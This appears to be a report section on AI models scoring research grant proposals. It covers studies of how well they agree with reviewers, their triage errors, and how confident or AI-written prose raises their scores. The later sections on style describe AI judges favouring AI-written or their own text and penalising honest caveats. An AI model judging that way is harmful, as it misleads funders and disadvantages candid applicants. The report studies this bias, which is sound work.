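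### Why a strong case can describe a weak project

Some of what makes a project succeed is hard to put in writing. In 1945 the economist Friedrich Hayek argued that central planners could never gather all the knowledge an economy needs, because much of it concerns local circumstances that only the people there know. Writing later about skills, the chemist and philosopher Michael Polanyi argued that people know more than they can tell. A battery chemist may know that one technician can make a fragile coating stick, or sense that a promising material will be troublesome, without being able to justify it on paper. A rival without that knowledge could write an equally convincing proposal.

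Reviewers can fill some of these gaps from their own experience, including their knowledge of unpublished failed experiments. They can also treat an applicant's record as evidence of skills that the proposal cannot show, which may be partly why CVs carry so much weight. A model that sees only the text lacks both sources of information. Proposals still have some value, since Li and Agha's reviewers found something useful in the applications even after adjustment for the applicants' records.

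Applicants also risk little by being too optimistic or using promotional language. A scientist does not have to repay a grant if the predicted breakthrough never comes, whereas a founder who puts her savings into a company could lose them, which gives investors some evidence that she believes in the company. Scientists' concern for their reputation discourages some exaggeration, especially when they need the same funder to renew a grant, but the renewal panel sees the results years after the first panel made its decision.

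Even a sound plan depends on the people who carry it out. They may lose a key colleague, find that a dataset is unusable, or fail to notice an unexpected result that matters more than the original question. One of the AI-generated ideas in Si and colleagues' study relied on a dataset that did not exist. A judge could have caught that by checking, but no judge could check how well a team will respond to unforeseen problems.

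Defenders of proposals can reply that writing one improves the project. A doctor who has to calculate how many patients a trial needs may discover that her clinic would take ten years to recruit them. Simsek and colleagues accept that writing a detailed plan makes researchers examine their ideas, and that reviewers' comments can improve the design, even if the proposal does not win. This is a good reason to ask for a plan, but not necessarily to rank people by it. Applicants would lose some of the benefit if they let an AI do the thinking for them.

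### How much better selection is worth

Even a weak predictor can be valuable if projects differ greatly in value. A formula from personnel selection gives the average gain per funded project, compared with choosing at random from the same applicants:

gain = validity × selection intensity × spread of project value

Validity here means predictive validity, the correlation across all applicants between proposal scores and the projects' eventual value. Selection intensity is the number of standard deviations by which the winners' average score exceeds the average of all applicants. It depends on the success rate, and is 1.40 when a funder accepts the top 20% and scores follow a bell curve. The spread is the standard deviation of the projects' value. The formula assumes that expected value rises linearly with the score.

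Suppose a funder receives 500 proposals and accepts 100, and that the value of the projects has a standard deviation of £500,000.

| Validity | Gain in standard deviations | Gain per project | Gain across 100 projects |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.14 | £70,000 | £7 million |
| 0.26 | 0.36 | £182,000 | £18.2 million |
| 0.5 | 0.70 | £350,000 | £35 million |

The 0.26 is illustrative, not an estimate of how well grant reviewers predict results. The correlation for all applicants is unknown. Fang and colleagues' correlation of 0.09 applies only to proposals in the top 20%. A standard correction for restriction of range would raise it to about 0.4 for the whole pool, but the correction assumes that the same linear relationship holds for the weakest proposals, which would then receive fewer than zero citations.

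The gain is smaller when a funder chooses among proposals that have already passed triage. If it accepts half of the shortlist, selection intensity falls to 0.80. With a validity of 0.1 and the same spread of value, scoring would add £40,000 per project compared with a lottery, and less if the shortlisted projects were more alike in value.

Small differences in validity can also outweigh savings on reviewing. In the example with 500 proposals, replacing judges whose validity is 0.26 with an AI judge whose validity is 0.20 would lose £42,000 per funded project, or £4.2 million in total. The AI would have to save more than that in money and reviewers' time to be worth using.

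## How AI systems score proposals and how accurate they are

Most tests of AI judges measure how closely they reproduce human reviewers' rankings. In the largest test on recent grant applications, the best model agreed with reviewers slightly less than the reviewers agreed with one another. That model was small, but much stronger ones have also struggled to choose between research proposals.

### From a proposal to a rank

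Thelwall and colleagues, who ran the test on grant applications, gave their models instructions much like those for human reviewers. They first told the model that it was an expert academic reviewer and listed the funder's criteria, such as the plan's feasibility. In one version they explained the criteria at length, and in another they only named them. They then set out UKRI's six-point scale, asked for a written assessment followed by a score, with fractions allowed, and ended with the text of the proposal.

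The researchers then repeated the request in different words, combining the two versions of the first part with five versions of the second, which used verbs such as "assess", "judge" and "critically evaluate". This gave ten runs per proposal. They ranked the proposals in each call by their average score across the ten runs.

Scoring a proposal several times helps because an LLM chooses its words partly at random, so the same proposal can get a 4 in one run and a 5 in the next. If four runs give a 4 and one gives a 5, the average of 4.2 suggests that the model rates the proposal slightly above a typical 4, which no single run would show. Changing the wording makes the scores vary more, which can make the average more informative.

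Averaging a model's scores over several runs reduces only the errors that change from run to run. If a model always overrates proposals that mention industrial partners, it will overrate them in every run. Suppose the variance is 1 for the proposals' merits, 3 for the model's fixed errors and 2 for its random errors. The correlation between its scores and merit is then √(1/6), or 0.41, for one run. Averaging ten runs cuts the random variance to 0.2 and raises the correlation to √(1/4.2), or 0.49. More runs could not raise it above 0.50. In the UK test, going from five runs to ten raised the best model's correlation with average reviewer scores only from 0.24 to 0.26.

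Combining different models can cancel errors that are specific to one model, but not errors that the models share. Ulf Sandström and Mike Thelwall tested this in *Can Large Language Models Evaluate Grant Proposal Quality?* The models they compared had an average correlation of 0.34 with one another but only 0.22 with expert reviewers. If the models agreed with one another only because each partly agreed with the experts, their correlation with one another should have been below 0.1. Their scores therefore had something else in common, which could be shared errors or merits that the experts missed. Averaging the models' scores improved agreement with the experts only slightly.

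### Scores that bunch together

Human reviewers' scores vary much more than models' scores. In the four UKRI calls, the reviewers' scores had a standard deviation of about 0.8 points, compared with about 0.3 for the best model's averages. In one call with 709 applications, that model's mean score was 4.73. If its scores followed a bell curve, about two-thirds of the proposals scored between 4.4 and 5.0, and about one in a hundred scored below 4 ("very good").

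A funder therefore could not use the model's scores with a fixed pass mark. If the funder rejected every proposal that scored below 3, it would reject almost none. It could instead reject the lowest-ranked fifth, but then tiny differences in score would decide the outcome for many applicants.

The narrow spread of the model's scores also matters if the model replaces one of three reviewers. In a plain average, its scores would have less than half as much influence on the ranking as either human's because they vary less. To give all three reviewers equal influence, the funder would have to stretch the model's scores or convert everyone's scores to ranks before averaging.

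### The test on 2,267 British applications

Thelwall and colleagues tested six models on 2,267 applications from 2023 to two of UKRI's research councils, the ESRC and the EPSRC. The scores from Google's Gemma 3 27B agreed best with the reviewers' scores. The table shows the model's average rank correlations across the four calls, next to the correlations between people.

| Comparison | Rank correlation |
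|---|---|
| Model and the average of the reviewers | 0.26 |
| Model and one reviewer | 0.19 |
| One reviewer and another | 0.24 |
| Model and the average of the panellists | 0.17 |
| Model and one panellist | 0.14 |
| One panellist and another | 0.38 |

The model is a little behind a typical reviewer, at 0.19 compared with 0.24. Its higher figure of 0.26 is not a fair comparison because it comes from matching the average of several reviewers, which is less noisy than a single reviewer and so easier to match.

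The gap is much larger for panellists. But they read the external reviews before scoring, so some of their agreement with one another probably comes from having read the same reviews, which the model was not given. Panellists also score only the proposals that reviewers liked, which makes agreement harder for both the panellists and the model.

Kendall's tau makes these correlations easier to picture. It is the share of proposal pairs that two judges put in the same order minus the share they put in opposite orders. If there are no ties, the judges agree on (1 + tau) / 2 of the pairs. The model's tau with the average reviewer scores was between 0.15 and 0.22, depending on the call, so it picked the proposal that reviewers preferred about 57% to 61% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. People do not do much better. If scores follow a bell curve, the correlation of 0.24 between two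 reviewers implies that they agree on about 58% of pairs.

These correlations also allow a rough estimate of how much the model would help as a third reviewer. The average score from two reviewers should have a correlation of about 0.62 with the average that a very large number of reviewers would give. Adding a third person would raise that correlation to 0.70. Adding the model instead would raise it to 0.66, about half as much of an increase, provided that the model's errors were unrelated to the reviewers' errors.

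The test probably understates what AI can do. The researchers had to work inside UKRI's offline system, which ruled out the leading commercial models, so they used open-weight models, which anyone can download, with at most 32 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers that store what a model has learned). Human reviewers saw the whole application, but the models read only the sections on vision and approach, even though their instructions also covered the team, the costs and ethics.

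It is less clear how much a larger model would have helped. The smallest version of Gemma did much worse than the largest, Gemma 3 27B. But DeepSeek R1 and Qwen 3, two slightly bigger models designed to reason at length before answering, also did worse than the 27B version.

### Old fellowships and neutron beams

Sandström and Thelwall used 142 applications for Swedish medical fellowships from 1994, which they obtained along with the experts' scores under Sweden's public records law. Gemma 3 27B again did best, with a correlation of 0.33. Where two expert panels had scored the same proposal, their scores had a correlation of 0.62, though this figure comes from only 26 proposals.

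The model achieved its 0.33 correlation from titles and summaries alone. With the full text, the correlation fell to 0.24, although the sample was too small to show that the full text made it worse. Sandström and Thelwall conclude that the models were guessing from patterns rather than evaluating the research. A proposal's topic or fashionable method may reveal a lot about how experts will score it. People may also guess from patterns, since the Dutch panellists in Simsek and colleagues' experiment made fairly similar choices with and without the full proposals.

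A test on requests for time at a physics facility found much closer agreement. The Spallation Neutron Source in Tennessee produces neutron beams that scientists use to study materials, and it receives more than 500 proposals each round. In *LLMs Can Assist with Proposal Selection at Large User Facilities*, Ding, Thomson and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash compare past proposals for three of the facility's instruments. The model read two proposals at a time, summarised and compared them, and chose the better one without scoring either.

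Comparing every pair of *n* proposals takes *n*(*n* − 1)/2 comparisons, or 435 for 30 proposals. That would be far too much work for a human panel, but at about half a cent per comparison, ranking 30 proposals with AI cost around $2. The researchers estimate that paying experts to review each proposal once would cost about $1,650. To turn the results into a ranking, they used the Bradley-Terry model, in which each proposal has a strength *s* and proposal *i* beats proposal *j* with probability *s*ᵢ / (*s*ᵢ + *s*ⱼ). They ranked the proposals by the strengths that best fit the wins and losses.

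The correlation between the AI and human rankings ranged from 0.2 to 0.8 across the rounds and was typically around 0.6. Comparing proposals in pairs may have helped. The task may also have been easier, since the proposals were two pages long and competed for the same instrument. But Ding and colleagues broke ties in each ranking by using the other one, which raises the correlation. Tied human scores could have been common, since each proposal had at most three reviewers.

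The same study is one of the few to check an AI judge against results. For each instrument, it calculated how highly the AI and the human reviewers had ranked the accepted proposals that later led to publications, on a scale from 0 (bottom) to 1 (top). A ranking unrelated to publications would score about 0.5. The AI scored 0.48 and the reviewers 0.47 on one instrument, and 0.54 and 0.51 on another, so neither showed much ability to pick out the productive proposals among those accepted. Ding and colleagues conclude that the AI was no worse than people at finding productive proposals.

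### Proposals with planted defects

In *Evaluating LLM-Based Grant Proposal Review via Structured Perturbations*, Thorne, James and colleagues (2026) tested whether a model notices what is wrong with a proposal, which agreement with reviewers does not show. They took six real EPSRC proposals in computer science and damaged them in 42 ways, one at a time, such as by inflating a budget, removing a key member of the team or deleting the explanations of abbreviations. A small open-weight model from OpenAI then reviewed each damaged version, and three other models checked whether its review had criticised the defect.

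The reviews caught 21% of the defects. Their highest rate was 41%, for mismatches between the proposal and the funding call. The researchers had created these by editing the call, and they suspect the edits stood out because the model had seen many such calls in training. The reviews caught only 6% of the defects in clarity, and none of the missing explanations of abbreviations. Human reviewers of the original proposals had complained about this kind of problem. LLMs are good at working out what an unclear passage means, which may make them poor at detecting that it is unclear.

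Thorne and colleagues also compared three ways of organising the review:

- The model reads the whole proposal at once. This caught 17% of the defects.
- The model reviews related sections separately. This caught 29%.
- A "council" of five AI personas, including a cost analyst and a sceptic about methods, reviews the proposal, and a chair combines their views. This caught 17%, although it needed far more computing.

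Reviewing by section also gave much more consistent scores. When the model scored the same versions repeatedly, the reliability of a single run was 0.50 for section-by-section review, 0.14 for the whole proposal at once and 0.11 for the council. By the Spearman-Brown formula, averaging ten runs would raise the 0.14 to about 0.62, but it would not help detect a defect that the model misses every time.

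The study did not give the damaged proposals to human reviewers, so it cannot show whether people would have caught more. It also used only one small model and six proposals from one university. Its comparison of comments may apply more widely. Experienced reviewers judged most of the model's comments valid, but many were about compliance issues, such as data protection, that the reviewers considered too minor to raise with a panel. The model was also more negative. When it read the whole proposal at once, 42% of its comments were criticisms, compared with 17% of human reviewers' comments.

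### Triage at a Spanish foundation

The la Caixa Foundation's triage of biomedical proposals has the best-documented mistakes among the systems in use. *AI-assisted prescreening of biomedical research proposals* explains how it works. The foundation trained three smaller language models on its past proposals and reviewers' scores, instead of instructing a general-purpose chatbot. Each model sorts new proposals into a bottom, middle or top class. The system flags a proposal only if all three models put it in the bottom class. Two experienced evaluators then look at it, and if either has a reasonable doubt, it goes to full review.

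In 2022 the foundation ran the system in secret alongside its normal process. The models flagged 116 of 546 proposals, and the evaluators overruled them on 30. One of the other 86 won funding in the normal process. If about 5% of all applicants won, as was usual in this programme, removing 86 proposals at random would have eliminated about four winners. The system therefore did better than chance, though it would still have denied one team its grant. The evaluators also rejected another eventual winner, one of 13 proposals that the models had not flagged but the foundation had mixed in.

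The system went live in 2023 and flagged 98 of 493 proposals. The evaluators reinstated 35 and confirmed the rejection of the other 63. One of the reinstated proposals reached the interviews but did not win. No one knows how many of the 63 would have won, because they never had a full review. The foundation planned to add rejected proposals to the bottom class when it retrained the models each year, so a mistaken rejection could make the models more likely to flag similar proposals.

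People who checked the models' flags in 2023 overturned more than a third of them. CRANE's applicants did not get a human check before they were rejected. *Innovative approaches to improve research assessment* (Carbonell Cortés and Bouzon Arnaiz, 2025) reports that by 2025 the foundation was still using the system and planned to make the algorithm public.

### An Indian test that a keyword search won

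A test on an Indian national funding programme shows how badly triage can go. The programme was for research on policy rather than technology, and a committee had selected 323 of 959 proposals for expert review. *Recall, Risk, and Governance in Automated Proposal Screening for Research Funding* (Nagarajappa, Koley and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of automating that step, using an LLM to judge whether each proposal's objectives fitted the programme and searching for hand-picked keywords.

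| | LLM | Keywords |
|---|---|---|
| Proposals let through | 244 | 370 |
| Committee's choices let through | 148 | 255 |
| Committee's choices rejected | 175 | 68 |
| Other proposals let through | 96 | 115 |

The LLM rejected 54% of the proposals the committee wanted, and the keyword search rejected 21%. The keyword search had an advantage because it let more proposals through, but the committee also wanted a larger share of them (69%, against 61% for the LLM).

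The LLM still agreed with the committee on 72% of all proposals, but a program that rejected every proposal would have agreed on 66%, because the committee rejected most of them. Overall accuracy is therefore a poor way to judge triage. Nagarajappa and colleagues argue that wrongly rejecting a good proposal is much worse than letting a weak one through, because later reviewers can still reject the weak one.

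The result may not apply to other LLMs. The researchers did not name the model, and they added rules that automatically excluded proposals containing certain phrases, which probably made the system stricter. MIT Solve's *The Future of Grant Making* describes a test in which a system based on GPT-4 was most reliable at checking eligibility and fit with funding priorities. A funder would have to test its own system on its past calls for proposals to know which result to expect.

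### Checking documents in Portugal

AI has a better record at checking facts in applications. *Leveraging LLMs to Streamline the Review of Public Funding Applications* (Marques, Duarte and colleagues, 2025) describes two Portuguese schemes that use OpenAI's GPT-4o. The larger one reimburses people for making their homes more energy-efficient and received about 80,000 applications, with an average of eleven documents each. The system reads the invoices and declarations, compares them with the application form and flags any mismatch for a person to check.

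In a sample of 200 cases, 88% of the system's outputs were accurate, and most of the errors were minor or easy to spot. Reviewers could skip about three-quarters of the manual checks, and their productivity rose by 20%. The share of applicants who appealed fell from 25.8% to 20.4%. The productivity and appeal figures compare results before and after the system was introduced, so other changes, such as reviewers gaining experience, may explain part of the improvement.

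These checks usually have a right answer, such as whether an invoice is for €1,254. The second scheme, which helps companies expand abroad, involves more judgement. The AI summarises business plans of more than 50 pages and suggests scores for some sections. When it classified companies' planned activities as marketing or organisational, it agreed with reviewers only about 70% of the time.

Marques and colleagues also report that once reviewers started using the tool, the average similarity between the AI's summaries and the reviewers' own rose from 0.77 to 0.99, where 1 means identical. They treat this as evidence that the tool helps reviewers work more consistently, but it could equally mean that reviewers were keeping the AI's text with few changes. When reviewers work from an AI's draft, their agreement with it is not independent evidence that the draft is right.

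Stanford Impact Labs avoided part of this problem by testing its AI on past applications that people had judged without it. As the first section described, the AI matched generalist reviewers at identifying the proposals that the lab had funded. One weakness of testing on old applications is that funded projects leave behind announcements and publications, which may be in the model's training data or turn up when it searches the literature. In its latest funding round, Stanford Impact Labs instead showed the AI's reports to its decision-makers shortly before they settled the shortlist. The reports included points about borderline proposals that human reviewers had missed, and helped the lab find suitable experts for the next stage.

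### Frontier models and research taste

Stronger models have so far done surprisingly badly at choosing between research proposals. *TASTE* (Baig, Joren and Benton, 2026) tested leading models on proposals for AI safety research. An earlier model, Claude Opus 4.6, wrote all the proposals, so a preference for AI-written text could not favour one proposal over another. Experienced safety researchers scored each proposal from 1 to 5, discussed their disagreements in pairs and then revised their scores.

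The final test has 92 pairs of proposals. The benchmark's creators kept only pairs in which the scores differed by at least two points and the researchers were strongly confident. They estimate that another researcher would agree with the preferred choice 77% of the time. The best model, Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, agreed 60% of the time. Two other leading models, Claude Opus 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, did about as well as guessing. With so few pairs, each model's result is uncertain by about 10 percentage points either way, so even Fable 5 may not be much better than chance. Baig and colleagues still think future models could close the gap with people.

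Baig and colleagues' estimate of human agreement was 53% before they added the discussion stage and removed the less confident judgements, so the 77% does not mean that experts usually agree this well. The final test therefore contains the pairs that people found clearest, which makes the models' failure more striking. But the test also provides little evidence about how models compare with people on close calls.

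Fable 5 did better, at 69%, on 74 pairs in which the two proposals answered different research questions. If those pairs are part of the 92, it must have been right on only about four of the other 18. Baig and colleagues found some evidence that when two proposals answer the same question, models give too much weight to how directly each one answers it. That would be a serious weakness in a funding call on a narrow topic, where every applicant addresses the same question.

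Experts' preferences are also an imperfect standard. A model that disagrees with them might sometimes be right, especially since expert scores predict results weakly. *TastyBench* instead asked models to predict from summaries which papers would gain citations faster. Models close to the frontier at the time did badly at this too, though *TastyBench* expresses doubt that citation speed is a good measure of research quality.

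### What quick feedback changes

AI agents have had more success with research problems where they can measure the results. In *Automated Researchers Can Reliably Mitigate Alignment Failures*, Chen, Wen and Kirchner had agents look for training methods that reduce ten kinds of bad behaviour in AI models, such as deception. The agents' best methods reduced these behaviours significantly. Public benchmarks already measure the behaviours, so anyone can test whether a method works without waiting for an expert to judge it.

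TASTE tests a single choice made without feedback. When results come quickly, a poor first choice uses some time and computing but also provides information. Suppose a researcher has ten ideas, each with an independent 20% chance of working. If she can fund only one and cannot tell them apart, she will succeed 20% of the time, but if she can test all ten, she will find at least one that works 89% of the time. Feedback may not be the only reason for the agents' success, though, since Chen and colleagues asked them to propose methods, not to judge other people's proposals.

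Quick results can also help developers train better judges. A model can learn from the results of thousands of hour-long experiments. Grants take years to produce results, which depend partly on luck, and rejected proposals produce none that the funder can use. Developers can train a model on reviewers' scores instead, as la Caixa did, but it will learn to imitate reviewers rather than predict which projects succeed.

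How much this matters depends on the resource. Someone allocating computing time could give many applicants a few hours each, then have an AI judge assess their first results as well as their proposals before deciding who gets more. A funder choosing between two ten-year studies of ageing couldn't try them out first in this way.

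## How writing style moves the score

Human and AI judges see a project only through the applicant's description of it. Better writing can make scores more accurate by helping the judge see merit that a muddled draft would hide. But it can also raise a score by impressing the judge without revealing anything about the project, which makes scores less accurate unless every applicant writes equally well.

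Weak projects can help show whether wording reveals merit or merely impresses judges. If a doctor rewrites the plan for a badly designed trial more clearly, the score may fall because the flaws are easier to spot, but if the new version is only more enthusiastic, the score may rise. So wording that reveals merit should widen the gap between strong and weak projects, while wording that merely impresses should raise the scores of both. Testing this properly means giving judges the same project in different words, which researchers have rarely done with grant proposals.

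### Promotional words and funding

*Promotional language and the adoption of innovative ideas in science* (Peng, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) counted promotional words in both funded and rejected proposals. The study covered 13,520 proposals to the Novo Nordisk Foundation, a large private funder in Denmark. It also covered 2,649 proposals to NIH and 561 to the National Science Foundation (NSF), all from one American university. The 139 words it counted came from earlier research on successful NIH applications. A word qualified if a writer could delete it or use a more neutral one without changing the information in the sentence. The list includes "revolutionary" and "unprecedented", but also "key", "first" and "robust".

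In a typical proposal, about one word in a hundred was promotional. At Novo Nordisk, the estimated chance of funding rose from 11% for proposals with the fewest promotional words to 21% for those with the most. That increase corresponds to about two extra promotional words per hundred, or nearly 60 in a proposal of average length. The estimates adjust for the applicant's record, age and gender, the type of grant and other features of the writing. The NIH and NSF proposals showed a similar pattern.

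Proposals with more promotional language also tended to be more novel and to lead to more prominent publications. Peng and colleagues rated a proposal as novel if it cited combinations of journals that researchers rarely cite together. Each extra percentage point of promotional words went with a novelty score 1.4 points higher, when the median score was about 8. Among funded projects, those with 2% promotional words published in journals with an average impact factor of 8.6, compared with 6.9 for those with 1%. (A journal's impact factor is the average number of citations its recent articles receive.)

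Peng and colleagues suggest that promotional words help communicate the merits of new ideas. If an applicant calls a dataset "the largest" because it is, the reviewer learns something. But the same correlations could appear if the words merely impressed reviewers, or if they had no effect and researchers with better projects wrote about them more excitedly. The statistical adjustments cannot rule out these explanations, because they account for the applicant's record but not the quality of the idea.

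Novelty probably does not explain the higher success rate, since proposals with higher novelty scores were not significantly more likely to win funding. The evidence on impact is ambiguous because it reflects the standing of the journals rather than citations to the papers. Journal editors may also respond to confident writing, so a persuasive author could win more funding and publish in better-regarded journals without doing better science.

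Peng and colleagues replaced promotional words in proposals with neutral synonyms, such as "specific" for "unique", and had a language model rate the tone. When they replaced all the promotional words, the tone became less positive in about 92% of the NIH proposals and 88% of the NSF ones. This confirms that the words sound positive, but the researchers didn't test whether reviewers would give the neutral versions lower scores. They call for direct tests of that.

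### Which styles human reviewers reward

Studies disagree about what kind of writing helps. In *The effect of writing style on success in grant applications* (2022), the Dutch researchers Peter van den Besselaar and Charlie Mom analysed applications for the ERC's Starting Grants, which offer early-career researchers up to €1.5 million. Longer sentences, more jargon and a strong narrative were all associated with higher scores, according to Times Higher Education's *How to write a grant application?* The researchers say that features of the writing explained a "moderate" share of the variance in scores. Style itself may not have caused all of that variance, since more sophisticated projects may need more technical language.

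A study of NSF grants found that abstracts with fewer common words and more storytelling were associated with larger awards, according to Social Science Space's *Writing style in abstract linked to NSF grant payout* (2019), although the data covered only funded projects. By contrast, *Toward predicting research proposal success* (2017) examined 369 NIH proposals and concluded that clearly articulated ones were more likely to win. Peng and colleagues found that a proposal's length and readability had little or no relationship with funding. Reviewers' tastes may differ between fields and funders. Horbach, Schneider and Sainte-Marie conclude in *Ungendered writing* (2022) that style seems unlikely to explain differences in funding rates between men and women in the natural and technical sciences.

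There is some experimental evidence that style affects human reviewers. Politzer-Ahles and colleagues (2020) compared ratings of the same scientific content in native-like and non-native-like English. The non-native-like versions received lower ratings, but the evidence was preliminary and covered only abstracts, according to Macharla Vasu, Joshi and colleagues (2026), in *Style over Substance?*

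### AI judges and AI-written proposals

AI judges seem to favour the style of AI writing. The most direct test on research proposals is *AI's Capability in Assisting Scientific Research in Physics, Astrophysics, and Cosmology II*, a 2026 study by Liu, Krishnaraj and colleagues, led from the University of Tokyo's Kavli IPMU research institute. Experts provided a title, background and goal for each of eight research projects. For each project, a graduate student or postdoc who worked on the topic wrote a one-page proposal without AI, and ChatGPT, Claude and DeepSeek each wrote another from the same material. Four scientists and two newer AI models then scored all 32 proposals from 1 to 5 without knowing which were AI-written.

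The scientists gave both the human-written and the AI-written proposals an average score of about 3.5. The AI reviewers also gave the human-written proposals about 3.5, but gave the AI-written ones about 4.4. The table shows how much higher the AI-written proposals scored on each part of the assessment.

| Aspect | Human reviewers | Claude Opus 4.8 | ChatGPT Pro 5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clarity and structure | +0.1 | +1.1 | +1.2 |
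| Suitable methods | −0.3 | +0.6 | +0.8 |
| Resources and tools | +0.2 | +1.2 | +1.1 |
| Feasibility, timeline and risks | −0.1 | +0.6 | +0.7 |
| Overall | 0.0 | +0.9 | +0.9 |

The AI reviewers' preference was strongest in their scores for clarity and structure and for resources and tools. ChatGPT Pro 5.5 gave full marks for clarity to every proposal that ChatGPT or DeepSeek had written, so its clarity scores were useless for choosing among them.

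The AI reviewers may have followed the scoring guide more literally than people did. The guide reserves top marks for plans that set out a logical sequence of steps, specify the software they need and address risks, all of which chatbots readily supply. The AI reviewers gave AI-written proposals higher marks even though they seemed able to recognise when these features were formulaic. When the researchers asked who had written each proposal, both models identified all 32 correctly, and the signs of AI authorship they listed included exhaustive lists of tools and boilerplate steps for reducing risk.

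Asking a model who wrote the proposals does not seem to have caused its preference for AI-written ones. The gap was just as large when the model scored the proposals before guessing who wrote them. A smaller model, Claude Sonnet 4.6, recognised only two-thirds of the AI-written proposals but still scored AI-written proposals about half a point higher than human-written ones.

The study covered only eight projects, so a few weak human proposals could affect the averages considerably. The scientists gave one human proposal just 2.4. They still preferred the human-written version in five of the eight projects, while the AI reviewers preferred the AI-written version in all eight. The four scientists also co-wrote the study, and they often disagreed with one another. The proposals were much shorter than most real ones, and the study did not test novelty, since every version of a project started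 from the same idea. The study also has no results from the projects, so it cannot show whether the people or the models judged the proposals better.

### The same research in different words

To separate style from content, Macharla Vasu and colleagues used 504 papers submitted to ICLR, a major machine-learning conference that had accepted half of them. They had Claude Opus 5 write a confident and a cautious version of each paper, with instructions to leave the methods, evidence and length unchanged. The confident versions used more words such as "clearly", and the cautious ones used more words such as "may". Six other models reviewed each version separately.

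| AI reviewer | Confident version scored higher | Cautious version scored higher | Only confident version accepted | Only cautious version accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 40% | 6% | 21.0% | 2.8% |
| GPT-5.5 | 20% | 8% | 5.6% | 1.0% |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 36% | 27% | 15.1% | 10.1% |
| GLM 4.7 | 55% | 19% | 19.6% | 7.9% |
| Gemma 3 27B | 52% | 9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen3 VL | 36% | 10% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

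In the remaining cases, the two versions tied. Every model tended to score the confident versions higher, though some of the changed decisions are noise. Gemini's scores for a single paper typically varied by more than a point between runs, so many of its decisions changed in both directions. Gemma and Qwen almost never changed a decision because they scored nearly every paper well above the acceptance threshold.

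Nearly every model gave the confident versions significantly higher scores, among both accepted and rejected papers. The confident wording seems to have raised scores by sounding impressive rather than by revealing merit, since revealing merit should have helped the better papers more.

Much of the effect was a penalty for caution. All six models scored the cautious versions lower than the original papers, but only GPT-5.5 and Gemma scored the confident versions significantly higher than the originals. The originals contained only 1.5 hedging words per thousand, compared with about 14 in the cautious versions, so most authors would gain less from a confident rewrite than the table suggests. *LLM-REVal* (2025) also reports that AI reviewers tended to give lower scores to papers that focus on limitations.

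Penalizing caution could do more harm in grant funding than in conference review. Reviewers can check the results in a finished paper however cautiously it is worded, but a proposal has few results or none. When a battery chemist writes that a coating "may" fail at high temperatures, that might be the only warning the funder gets. An AI judge that marks down such warnings would reward applicants who leave them out.

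A model can agree well with human reviewers and still favor confident writing. Claude Sonnet 4.6's scores matched those of ICLR's human reviewers more closely than the reviewers' scores matched one another's, yet it had the strongest preference for confident writing. Gemma 3 27B, the model that agreed best with UKRI's reviewers in the study by Thelwall and colleagues, scored the confident versions half a point higher on average on a scale from 1 to 10. That is equivalent to about 0.28 points on UKRI's six-point scale. Since Gemma's scores for UKRI proposals had a standard deviation of only about 0.3, a shift of that size would lift a middling proposal past roughly 30% of its competitors.

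Macharla Vasu and colleagues also compared plainer versions, typical of non-native English speakers, with versions that had the wider vocabulary and more varied sentences typical of native speakers. The models scored the two almost equally. Both were grammatical, though, so the models might still mark down proposals with obvious language errors.

The evidence on length is weaker. A 2026 study by Kousha and Thelwall, which Macharla Vasu and colleagues summarise, found that in many fields text length was more closely associated with ChatGPT's assessments of research than with experts'. Longer texts may contain more research, so this does not show that padding a text would raise its score. The AI-written papers in *LLM-REVal* were shorter than the human-written ones, so a preference for AI writing is not necessarily a preference for length.

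### Are the models biased or right?

AI judges might prefer AI-written text because it is better. They might also prefer it because it is familiar, or because language models write in a style they have learned to treat as good, as *Extreme Self-Preference in Language Models* (2025) points out.

People sometimes share AI judges' preference for AI-written text. *AI-written peer reviews outscored top human experts in blind comparisons* (Dolan, 2026) describes a Harvard study of feedback on unpublished papers. An AI judge usually chose the AI-written reviews over those by well-paid experts, and so did people who had edited journals. A funder therefore cannot conclude that an AI judge is biased just because it gives AI-written proposals high scores.

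Laurito and colleagues (2025) had models choose between human-written and AI-written descriptions of the same things. GPT-4 chose the AI-written abstract for 77% of scientific papers, according to *AI Research Briefs*. Dataconomy's *New research finds AI prefers content from other AIs* (2025) reports that human evaluators had a much weaker and less consistent preference for AI text.

Stronger models may not be fairer judges. Tech Times' *When AI Grades AI* (2026) reports that Yang and colleagues studied 20 models and found that the more capable ones were no less prone to favouring their own output, and were sometimes more prone to it.

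It is less clear whether AI judges favour AI writing in general or mainly their own. Liu and colleagues found no sign that models favoured proposals from their own company's models, and both AI reviewers gave ChatGPT's proposals the highest scores. But the study had only eight proposals from each author, so it could easily have missed a modest preference. An experiment on résumés found that models preferred their own writing to other models' writing. Feedbagel's *Study Finds AI Hiring Tools Favor AI-Generated Resumes Over Human-Written Ones* reports that, in the experiment's simulations, candidates who used the same model as the employer were 23% to 60% more likely to make the shortlist than equally qualified candidates. If the same happened with grants, applicants could gain an advantage by guessing which model the funder uses.

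### Possible remedies

Funders could leave less room for style by giving applicants a structured form, but the Kavli IPMU study suggests that headings and word limits are not enough. All its proposals used the same one-page template and visual format, and ChatGPT had corrected the grammar in the human-written ones. The AI reviewers still scored the AI-written versions almost a point higher. A form that asked for specific facts, such as how many patients a clinic sees each year, might work better, because applicants could not improve their answers with better prose. None of these studies tested such a form.

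Funders could also stop scoring clarity. In the Kavli IPMU study, however, this would have reduced the AI-written proposals' average advantage with the AI reviewers only from about 0.9 points to 0.8, because these reviewers rated them higher on every other aspect too. Not scoring clarity would also remove any reward for helping reviewers understand the project.

A more ambitious remedy is to have a model rewrite every proposal in the same style before anyone judges it. Macharla Vasu and colleagues showed that a model can change a text's style while keeping most of its content. Their rewritten papers scored between 0.90 and 0.98 out of 1 on an automatic check of factual consistency. But they used rewriting to reveal bias, and did not test whether giving every paper the same style would make judging fairer or more accurate.

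Rewriting could also introduce new problems. A rewritten paper or proposal could lose one crucial condition, such as a warning that an experiment depends on access to a particular laser, and still score well on an overall consistency check. Applicants would need time to check the new version. A faithful rewrite would also keep the long tool lists and standard paragraphs about risk that AI-written proposals tend to include, so it might not remove much of their advantage. If a proposal is unclear because the applicant has not thought the project through, a fluent rewrite could hide that from the judge.

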